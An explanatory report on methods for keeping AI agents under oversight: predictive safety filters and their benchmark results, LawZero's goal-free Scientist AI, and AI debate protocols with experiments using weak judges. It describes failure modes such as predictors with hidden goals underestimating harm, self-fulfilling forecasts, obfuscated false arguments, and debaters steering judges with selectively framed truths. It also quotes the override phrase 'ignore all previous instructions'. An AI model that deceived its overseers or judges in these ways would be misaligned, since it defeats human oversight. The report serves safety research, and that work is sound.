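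The largest gain came on WASP, a benchmark of injected instructions for web agents. A GPT-4o agent followed the safety policies in 97.6% of tasks, up from 54.8%, and its task success rose from 63.1% to 97.6%. However, a filter that judges actions without predicting their consequences reached 92.9% compliance, so prediction can account for only a small part of the improvement. On tasks with long-term risks, where prediction should help most, the agent complied 93.2% of the time without a filter, which left little room for improvement. With Chen and colleagues' filter, it complied 100% of the time.

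*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with mixed results. The test compared four agents with and without a filter modeled on SafePred. The safety and completion scores in the table are for office-style digital tasks and run from 0 to 100. The last column is the share of simulated household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

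| Agent's model | Safety score | Task completion | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The filter made all four agents safer on digital tasks, but only Gemini improved on household tasks. With the filter, the models processed 6.3 times as much text on digital tasks and 3.2 times as much on household tasks. When the agents could choose whether to consult the predictions, the safety score fell for two of the four.

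Zhao and colleagues then reversed the filter's decisions for the Qwen agent, so that it blocked actions it predicted to be safe and allowed those it predicted to be risky. The safety score rose to 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that can do almost nothing breaks few rules, as in the bandit with α near 0, so a filter's safety score means little without the completion score.

Several predictors also missed more risky actions when predicting more than one step ahead. Their overall accuracy often stayed high because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but catches none of the risky ones.

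Lin and colleagues predict a compact numerical summary of the next state with a small neural network, which takes less computation than a language model. During training, they label the steps before a harmful action as partly risky, with higher values closer to the harm, so that the network learns to recognize early signs. They also choose their two thresholds with a conformal method, but they do so before deployment, using the filter's scores on a sample of safe runs. This calibration can limit false alarms on similar runs, but it cannot limit misses because the sample contains no harmful actions.

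## The Scientist AI: a predictor built to have no goals

Some of the filters in the previous section use a language model to predict harm. Such a model is trained first to imitate people and then to please them, and it could acquire a goal in training that makes it systematically underestimate harm. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, is trying to build a predictor with no goals. It calls the design Scientist AI and plans to use it first as a predictive oversight layer for other developers' agents.

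Bengio and several coauthors had proposed the design earlier that year in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They attributed the danger of AI agents to their combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act on the world. LawZero holds that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one outcome to another. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, compared such a system to a weather model, which predicts rain but has no preference about whether it rains.

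In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues followed with a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They argue that their training method would be very unlikely to produce a predictor that works toward a harmful outcome. Their main worry is implicit agency, goal-directed behavior that no designer specified. They see two sources of it in current models. A model that imitates human writing may pick up the drives to pursue goals and protect itself, because the writing is full of people who do both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them.

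### How text becomes a probability

The developers would first sort the training data into two kinds of record, a step they call contextualization. A factual record states a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven result. Anything else becomes a record of which source asserted it, where and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record that the FAQ stated this is true, even though the statement is false.

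The truth of X becomes a latent variable, a fact that nobody has observed and that the predictor must infer. To explain why S asserted X, the predictor has to estimate how probable X is. Suppose an engineer's note reads "folder B is a copy of folder A", and the predictor would otherwise put the chance of this at 50%. If the engineer would write the note 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, the probability rises to 75%:

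> (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

A matching note from a second, equally reliable engineer who checked separately would raise the probability to 90%. A web page that only copied the first note should not raise it at all, which is one reason to record sources and dates. An ordinary language model learns how likely people are to write the sentence, and that likelihood can be high for a popular falsehood.

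The method depends on the predictor treating "X is true" as a claim about the world rather than a claim that people believe X. Bengio and colleagues expect this because one fact can explain many people's statements more compactly than a separate explanation for each statement. They present this as an assumption that developers should test.

Training then moves the predictor's answers toward the posterior:

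> Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement, x is the context, and Dₙ is the dataset of n records. P₀ is the prior, which favors theories with short descriptions. The training loss, a measure of error, is zero only if the predictor, Q, matches the posterior probability for every query. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because its answers depend only on the prior and the data. An honest predictor can still be wrong, for instance when it has too little data.

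The predictor can answer in one pass through the network or with help from an Explainer, a second model that proposes intermediate statements. The predictor estimates how likely those statements are and what follows if they are true, and averages over the possibilities. In the folder example from the previous section, the Explainer might propose "this folder holds the only backup", and a person could read that statement and see where the final estimate came from. The Scientist AI approximates the same kind of average as the filter that permitted the deletion in that example, so its caution depends on where its designers set the threshold for blocking an action.

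### The rule for withholding an answer

A deployment layer, which LawZero calls the Scaffold, decides what to do with a prediction. It is ordinary code with explicit rules that people can audit. Before releasing an answer, it asks the predictor how likely a specified harm H is if the answer goes out, and how likely H is if the system abstains. It then compares the two on a logarithmic scale:

> excess = logit Q(H | c, release) − logit Q(H | c, abstain)
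>
> where logit p = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The context c includes the query and may include earlier ones. If the excess reaches the harm threshold α, the system withholds the answer. Suppose the predictor estimates the risk of harm at 2% with the answer and 0.1% without it. The logits are −3.89 and −6.91, so the excess is about 3.0, which means that releasing the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about 20. A system with α = 2 withholds the answer.

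LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm. The user receives only a symbol meaning "no prediction".

Because the rule measures the relative increase in risk, it allows larger absolute increases when the baseline risk is high. An answer that raises the risk from 20% to 50% has an excess of only 1.4, so the system with α = 2 would release it even though it adds 30 percentage points of risk. The same system would withhold the earlier answer, which adds less than 2 percentage points. Designers who care about total harm would need a lower α or a second limit on the absolute risk.

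The rule also assumes that abstaining is safe. For an agent, the equivalent of abstaining is a cautious default action, and there may not be one. For example, if a server is about to run out of disk space, doing nothing can also lose data. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

Small increases in risk can add up even when each action stays under the threshold, so the safety case also limits the total increase over the whole period of use. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing that limit among individual answers, but they have not worked out how the risks of separate answers combine. For now they assume that a filter with exact posteriors would stay within the limit.

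### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues' central training requirement is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards, penalizes or selects a predictor because of the effects of its answers. Reinforcement learning from human approval, by contrast, uses those effects as its training signal. If a user asks whether a business plan will succeed and raters prefer encouragement, training makes encouraging answers more likely, whether or not the plan is good. The Scientist AI's loss compares its probability with a fixed dataset, so people's reactions to the answer don't affect the loss.

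A system rewarded only for accuracy could make its own forecasts come true, if those forecasts affect the world and training scores them after the event. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian player at the World Cup who has to predict how Brazil will do. The player could predict a loss and then play badly to make the prediction correct. Under consequence invariance, the outcome of a forecast has no influence on the training run that produced the predictor. Developers may add the outcome to a later dataset as an ordinary record and train a new predictor on that dataset.

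The requirement also bars developers from choosing a saved version of a model because it made fewer errors in actual use. The same reasoning would rule out choosing the version customers liked best, which is a hard rule for companies to follow with a commercial product.

The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, and the deployment layer depends on those forecasts. Sometimes more than one answer would be correct if the predictor gave it. If depositors trust the system, a forecast of a 5% chance of a bank run may leave the chance at 5%, while a forecast of 90% may cause enough panic to make 90% correct. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the deployment layer, which could follow a written rule to pick the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

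They also define the property mathematically. Take any relabeling σ of future events that leaves the past unchanged and preserves all the prior probabilities. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

> Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ and every query. In other words, it treats futures that the prior cannot tell apart in the same way. In their example, a point on a line moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast itself sets the chance of a step to the right, within limits of 25% and 75%. A predictor could use this to steer the point toward position 5 by forecasting "right" whenever the point is below 5 and "left" whenever it is above. But mirroring left and right is an allowed relabeling, and it turns this strategy into one that steers toward −5. A predictor that is invariant under the mirroring can't favor either target.

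But it can steer toward 0, because the mirror image of 0 is 0. So the protection depends on how many symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyze. They also require only the training process to be invariant, since an untrained network would almost certainly violate invariance and a partly trained one might too. They say the formal requirement is difficult to test from a system's behavior, and exactly how it relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences is still an open question.

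### The bound on dangerous predictors

Invariance removes a reason for training to favor dangerous predictors, but training could still arrive at one by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, with the filter in place, its use over the whole period raises the log-odds of H by more than the total allowed. They then group all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that the predictors in a band have about the same overall error. The main result is:

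> P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any band. The share in every band after training is therefore at most C × R, so the average over all bands can't be larger. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most 0.1%. If C were a million, the bound would be 100%, which rules out nothing.

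The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues describe a filter for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. Suppose harming each user takes 100 replies that the filter wrongly passes as safe. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer the number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

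The geometric version of the argument treats each predictor in a band as a point on a sphere with one dimension for each possible query. In the simplest case, the points are spread evenly. If m of the d queries matter for the harm, a typical predictor has a fraction m/d of its total squared error on them. With 10,000 such queries out of a billion, that fraction is one in 100,000, and the chance that a random predictor has even 1% of its error on those queries is below e^(−29,000,000).

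But a neural network's errors are correlated. A network that has wrongly learned that a certain style of conversation is harmless will make that error with every user. If one false belief caused all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example, the share of dangerous predictors would be 1% instead of 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues recognize in general terms that their estimate fails if harmful errors lie along directions in which the network can vary a lot without changing its loss.

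The argument for a small C relies on consequence invariance. Since the training signal contains nothing about what happens after deployment, it can't directly favor dangerous predictors. It could still favor them by coincidence, if they shared some property that affects training, such as the size of their gradients (the corrections that training applies). Bengio and colleagues propose comparing models with similar losses to see whether such properties predict dangerous behavior.

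Nobody has measured either factor, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither is directly computable in practice. Random networks almost never reach the low loss of a trained one, so sampling them would reveal little about the bands that matter. Testers could refute the claim that R is small by searching a narrow band and finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none would not confirm it. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the chance of a dangerous system "extremely small" under the stated conditions, but nobody knows yet whether a real system would meet them.

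Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler result that does not need the assumption about C. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the system becomes as safe as one whose filter uses exact posteriors. This argument does not cover a predictor whose training stops early, as any real training run must.

### What the safety case excludes

The bound concerns harm that comes from the predictor's own misalignment. Bengio and colleagues exclude several other sources of harm:

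- Honest error. The predictor may underestimate a risk because it has too little data or computing power.
- Misuse. People may use accurate predictions to do harm, or remove the filter.
- Adversarial queries and injected instructions, along with deliberate manipulation of the training data.
- Agents built on top of the predictor, and groups of predictors that interact.

The first exclusion matters a great deal for an action filter. In variant A of the server example, the agent mistakes the only backups for a duplicate. If the available records also suggest a duplicate, an honest predictor will assign a low risk and the filter will allow the deletion. This harm requires only one wrong estimate, whereas the argument for a small R applies to harms that require many coordinated wrong estimates. The harm bounds from cautious theories in Bengio's 2024 paper address this kind of uncertainty more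 directly, but they require exact posteriors.

LawZero expects some resistance to injected instructions. The predictor's input would record that someone wrote "ignore all previous instructions", which gives the predictor no reason to obey those words. An attacker could still mislead it with false evidence, such as a forged log showing that a second backup exists. Bengio and colleagues leave the study of such attacks to future work.

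### Could hidden goals still arise?

A network trained on a harmless objective might still develop a goal of its own. It could answer almost every question accurately and underestimate harm only where that served the goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would either show up in the Explainer's statements, where an auditor could find it, or require a sustained pattern of false harm estimates. Training penalizes those errors because the design reserves a minimum share of training queries for questions about harm.

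That reply is weaker if the false estimates are rare. An error on a few critical queries barely changes the average loss, so a predictor that makes it can have about the same loss as many harmless ones. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network may hold beliefs it never expresses in words. In both cases the argument then relies on the bound and its two unmeasured factors.

One objection in *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 proposal, is that training on human writing brings back the problem of a model that can play a malicious character. LawZero's answer is contextualization: the predictor learns that a person wrote something and never has to continue the text in that person's voice. But it would still have to model malicious people well. Bengio and colleagues argue that an accurate predictor would retain enough information to reproduce an ordinary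 language model's next-word predictions. That would include information about how a manipulative person writes, so the predictor's safety depends on using this information only to make predictions.

The post also objects that a harmless predictor may give dangerous advice. Asked how to cure cancer, it might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent to do the research. The deployment layer should withhold the plan if the predictor predicts that releasing it would cause harm. If the predictor misses the harm through an honest error, the layer releases the plan, and the safety case does not cover the agent that someone then builds.

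### Matching the agent's ability

Bengio said at LawZero's launch that the filter must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. A less capable predictor might fail to predict what a plan would lead to, or miss an agent's attempt to hide it. Auto mode shows that a filter can be useful without being the most capable model available, but most of the dangerous commands in its main test were obvious.

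The forum post's author doubts that a system without goals can keep up with systems that have them, because good science involves choosing experiments, which a predictor that only studies existing data can't do. The author also draws on causal inference, the study of how to learn causes from data. If two things tend to occur together, either may cause the other, or a third may cause both, and it is often impossible to tell which from observation alone.

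The theoretical point is weaker than it looks, because the dataset would include the results of experiments that people have already run. A commenter on the post also notes that causes generally come before their effects, and that people usually describe causes correctly. The practical point is harder to answer. Bengio and colleagues would let the deployment layer use searches, simulations and other tools when these reduce the predictor's error on the current query. That restores some ability to investigate, but the bound does not cover the part of the system that would decide what to investigate.

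Bengio told Wiblin that training for truth might even make the system more capable than current models. Wiblin doubted this, since AI companies would then have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to what they already do. Both explanations are plausible, but they are not evidence that the system would be more capable. The July paper does not test whether a predictor trained this way would match a language model of the same size.

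Bengio also described a way to turn the predictor into an agent. A program could use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. He said a modified form of training could give this agent the same kind of guarantee, but the published safety case covers only the predictor.

### Time, money and a first prototype

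Even if the design works, it may arrive after companies have deployed agents too capable for any existing filter to check. Bengio did not assure Wiblin that it would be ready in time. He argued that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies trying several approaches, and said he saw no better one. That is a good reason to fund the research, but not a reason for a company to count on the result when planning its own safeguards.

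LawZero plans to begin with the filter, which needs no agent of its own. According to LawZero, Iulian Serban, a research director there, expects it to examine the actions, responses and history of other AI systems and block harmful actions and responses. The Logic reports that the organization hopes to work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, to build the method into their models. Much of the data and many of the techniques behind current models would carry over.

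LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists when Wiblin interviewed Bengio in April 2026. In September, the Canadian and German governments committed C$300 million, BetaKit reported. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing capacity in Canada, which LawZero will set up with the data-center companies Hypertec and 5C. This is still far less than the billions it would cost to train a predictor at the scale of the leading models.

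The July paper reports no experiments and gives requirements for contextualization but no algorithm. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. TRT World reported at the launch that LawZero would first demonstrate the method with open-source models. A prototype built from an existing language model could show whether the method improves harm predictions, but the safety case would not apply to it because Bengio and colleagues assume a predictor trained only on contextualized records.

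Some of their assumptions would take fairly few resources to test on a small model. Developers could check whether the model gives different probabilities to "X is true" and "people say X" when the two should differ, whether its answer stays the same when they reword X, and whether it avoids giving high probabilities to two contradictory claims.

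## Debate: two models argue so that a weaker judge can reward the right answer

Debate is a training scheme for cases where a judge can't reliably assess a model's answers without help. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests adding a second model of equal ability that argues against the first. The judge then only has to decide which side argued better, which may be easier than working out the answer.

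### The rules of the game

Papers on debate usually name the two models Alice and Bob. In the simplest version:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks the winner.
5. The winner receives a reward, and the loser loses the same amount.

The verdict J in the training formula is therefore +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training makes each debater more likely to give the kinds of answers and statements that win. Irving and colleagues propose self-play, in which one model plays both sides, as programs did to master Go. Because people don't have time to judge every debate, another model can learn to predict their verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, developers can stop at step 2 and use the answer without a debate.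 An agent needs one debate per action during training, but can also act without debating afterwards.

Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a debater does best by telling the truth, because the opponent will expose any lie.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who decided before that last reply would have missed a relevant fact, so the debate continues until one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has conceded that Alaska was not the best answer. This rule keeps a debate short because the debaters follow only one line of argument.

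### A code review that ends with a version number

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a debate for training a model that writes large pull requests (proposed sets of code changes):

1. Alice submits the pull request.
2. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input.
3. Alice traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right.
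4. Bob disputes one step of the trace, where the code calls a library function. He says the function doesn't do what Alice claims.
5. Alice cites the library's documentation.
6. Bob replies that the production system runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

The judge now only has to check which version is in production. If Bob is right about it, he wins, and training makes Alice less likely to write such code. If he is wrong, Alice wins, even though the judge hasn't read most of the pull request. That verdict is reliable only if Bob picked the best objection available, because if he overlooked a real bug in another file, training rewards Alice for faulty code.

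### What the PSPACE theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to show how much debate could expand the set of questions a judge can answer. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only questions that it can solve quickly. If a model proposes an answer, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check. Each further turn of debate lets it handle harder questions. When the number of turns can also grow polynomially, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

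For example, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 |
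| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime, 10 is not |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up and that 9 is 3 × 3, so Bob wins. Each round halves the range, so a debate about the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ takes only 100 rounds, although the range contains more than 10³⁰ numbers.

The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that both debaters play optimally with unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, has to know the true count in each half, which no real computer could work out for a range that large. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect practical models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

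*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any yes-or-no function that a circuit of s logic gates can compute, the judge needs to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits of the debate. With about a million gates, that is 23 bits. However, these are bits of a formal computation, and a person judging an argument in English has to read and understand whole sentences.

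The 2018 paper also includes a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of each digit. It identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were random. Two programs then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the other had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when it didn't. The programs couldn't lie about a pixel's color, whereas models that argue in words can give the judge false evidence.

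### False arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The prime-counting debate works because Bob can tell which half contains the error. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a debater makes a false argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

Her example uses a number x that is the product of two very large primes. Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that this is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of x. At least one of these claims must be false, but Bob doesn't know which. He has to pick an interval, which Alice then divides further.

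Suppose Alice makes ten claims in each round and only one is false. If Bob guesses which one it is, his chance of picking the false claim in all five rounds is 1 in 100,000. The last claim the judge checks is therefore almost always true, and Alice wins. Training then rewards a false answer even though the judge made no mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments appeared without prompting in Barnes's experiments, so the problem is not limited to mathematics.

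### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Alice can no longer use the factor argument, because she would have to cover far too many possible factors one by one. With this rule, an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

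Some steps are matters of opinion, so the protocol also has a version for uncertain judgments. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn and excludes a study because of a flaw in its methods. She has to state how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters judge the question. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

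This version requires that the conclusion not depend too heavily on small differences of opinion:

> change in the probability of the final answer < K × largest change in the probability of any single judgment

The number of human ratings grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. It can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though proofs of this kind often use much larger numbers than a working system would need.

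Writing the argument is the larger burden. For the pull request, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, including the parts that Bob never questions. The protocol can't be used at all if there is no argument of manageable length that a person could check.

### Putting probabilities on the claims

Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to short debates in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each one instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches one that a person can judge. Alice earns a reward only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and the reward depends on how large the error is.

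Under these rules, Alice gains very little from the factor argument. If one of ten claims is false and nobody knows which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his estimate is off by about 1 point.

For an honest Alice to win, she must know the answers to all the subclaims, and her argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε,

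> P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

A lower ρ means that the conclusion depends less on any small set of subclaims. If a conclusion requires ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

An honest Bob can beat a false argument on average even when the argument is unstable. The protocol rejects Alice's unstable arguments even when they are true, because it doesn't separate the true ones from the false ones. For a training signal, rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one, but the model then earns no reward for some correct answers.

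Two further limitations would matter in practice. The computation Bob needs grows roughly with q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. The factor is 1,536 for three subclaims and more than 10 billion for ten, so each claim has to divide into only a few parts. The theorem's guaranteed reward for honesty also shrinks with every level of subclaims. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it can be as low as 1/4,096 of the maximum, which may be hard to detect in a noisy training run.

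### Objecting to fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) simplified the protocol. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob either wins by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, or picks a subclaim to debate further.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a question support her, and says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support her, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. Bob can then pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing where the flaw is, and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim. If Alice instead claims the support of exactly 50 papers, a single error would overturn her majority. Bob would probably miss that error by picking at random, so he objects that the argument is too sensitive to small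 errors.

Bob's chance of staying with a false claim through d rounds is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repeated debates give him a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once. Checking every claim at the lowest level would take 99³, or about 970,000, checks. The factor argument would lose immediately under a limit of ρ = 4, because it fails if even one of its ten intervals contains a factor.

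This protocol also gives a stronger guarantee for honesty than prover-estimator debate does. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the opponent does, and this holds for every question. Prover-estimator debate guarantees correct answers only on average, so it could fail on a few questions, including whether to delete a customer database. But both protocols cover the same kinds of problems, so a true claim that exactly 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion still loses under this protocol.

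Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgment comes from queries for individual verdicts. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find the flaw. To do better, researchers would have to assume something about how people's judgments relate to one another.

### Experiments with weak judges

None of these proofs shows that language models argue, or that judges decide, as the theorems require. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer with no opponent.

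The main early experiments date from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Kenton and colleagues tested weak models as judges of stronger ones on mathematics, code and logic, and found smaller gains. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage also shrinks when the judge can read the text, so part of the early gain came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked. Many experiments also made the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. Zhang and colleagues note that when people played the consultant, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A model that can choose its own answer may be a less misleading consultant, which would make consultancy a stronger baseline.

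Elasky and colleagues therefore let the models choose their positions and showed the judge the whole problem. A proposer writes a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, agrees or disagrees with it. Both then argue for two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

The experiments used 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids. A program can check the answers to both. The measure was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

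| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain over consultancy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
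| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, where judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often than under consultancy and rejected correct ones about as often. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

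The first result in the table depends partly on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the judge did better under consultancy, and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure more reliable. Extra text from the proposer's side doesn't explain the gain, at least on the programming problems, where adding a second consultant made no clear difference in one pairing and made the judge worse in another.

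The pairings where debate helped differed from the others in two ways. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the problem instead of repeating the critic. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had done its own check 82% of the time under consultancy but only 31% of the time in debates. The two differences appeared together in all five pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

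The back-and-forth of debate added almost nothing. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening position reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases, and their accuracy stayed within 3 points of the critic's. A single independent review would therefore have worked about as well, so these results support adding a critic more than they support the longer exchange that the theory depends on.

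Elasky and colleagues did not train any model on the judges' verdicts. Their critics had not learned to win debates, so they had no incentive to mislead the judge. Training would create that incentive, and the experiment does not show whether honest arguments would still win.

### When the debaters are much stronger than the judge

Elasky and colleagues also replaced the 35B judge in the first pairing with the 122B model that was already debating. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, since a critic adds little for a judge that can find the errors alone. With the stronger judge, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 under consultancy but hardly changed under debate.

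Debate's larger gain over consultancy when the capability gap is wide does not mean that oversight is more likely to succeed there. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) studied how often oversight succeeds in four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a game about backdoors hidden in code, and wargames. It measured capability in Elo points, the chess rating scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1.

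According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given capability gap, but all four became less reliable as the overseen system grew stronger. They studied nested oversight, in which one model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a model stronger still. Failures accumulate along such a chain. If each of five links worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only 59% of the time.

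### True statements with a hidden purpose

A debater might also argue for the right answer while using the debate to influence what the judge believes about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can usually choose which true statements to make, in what order, and how to frame them. For example, a debater could correctly show that a folder is a duplicate, but choose only evidence that also makes the company's storage provider look unreliable. The judge would reach the right verdict about the folder but form a distorted view of the provider.

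Holland and colleagues formalize a narrower case, in which a debater reveals information about a hidden fact unrelated to the question. They use the 2023 protocol for uncertain judgments, in which Alice's probabilities need only be accurate to within a small margin. She can shift each one slightly up or down depending on the hidden fact, without making an error large enough for Bob to win.

Each shift reveals very little, but the information adds up over many rounds. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time if the hidden fact is true and 49% of the time if it is false. An observer learns almost nothing from one toss but can correctly identify the fact about 98% of the time from 10,000 tosses.

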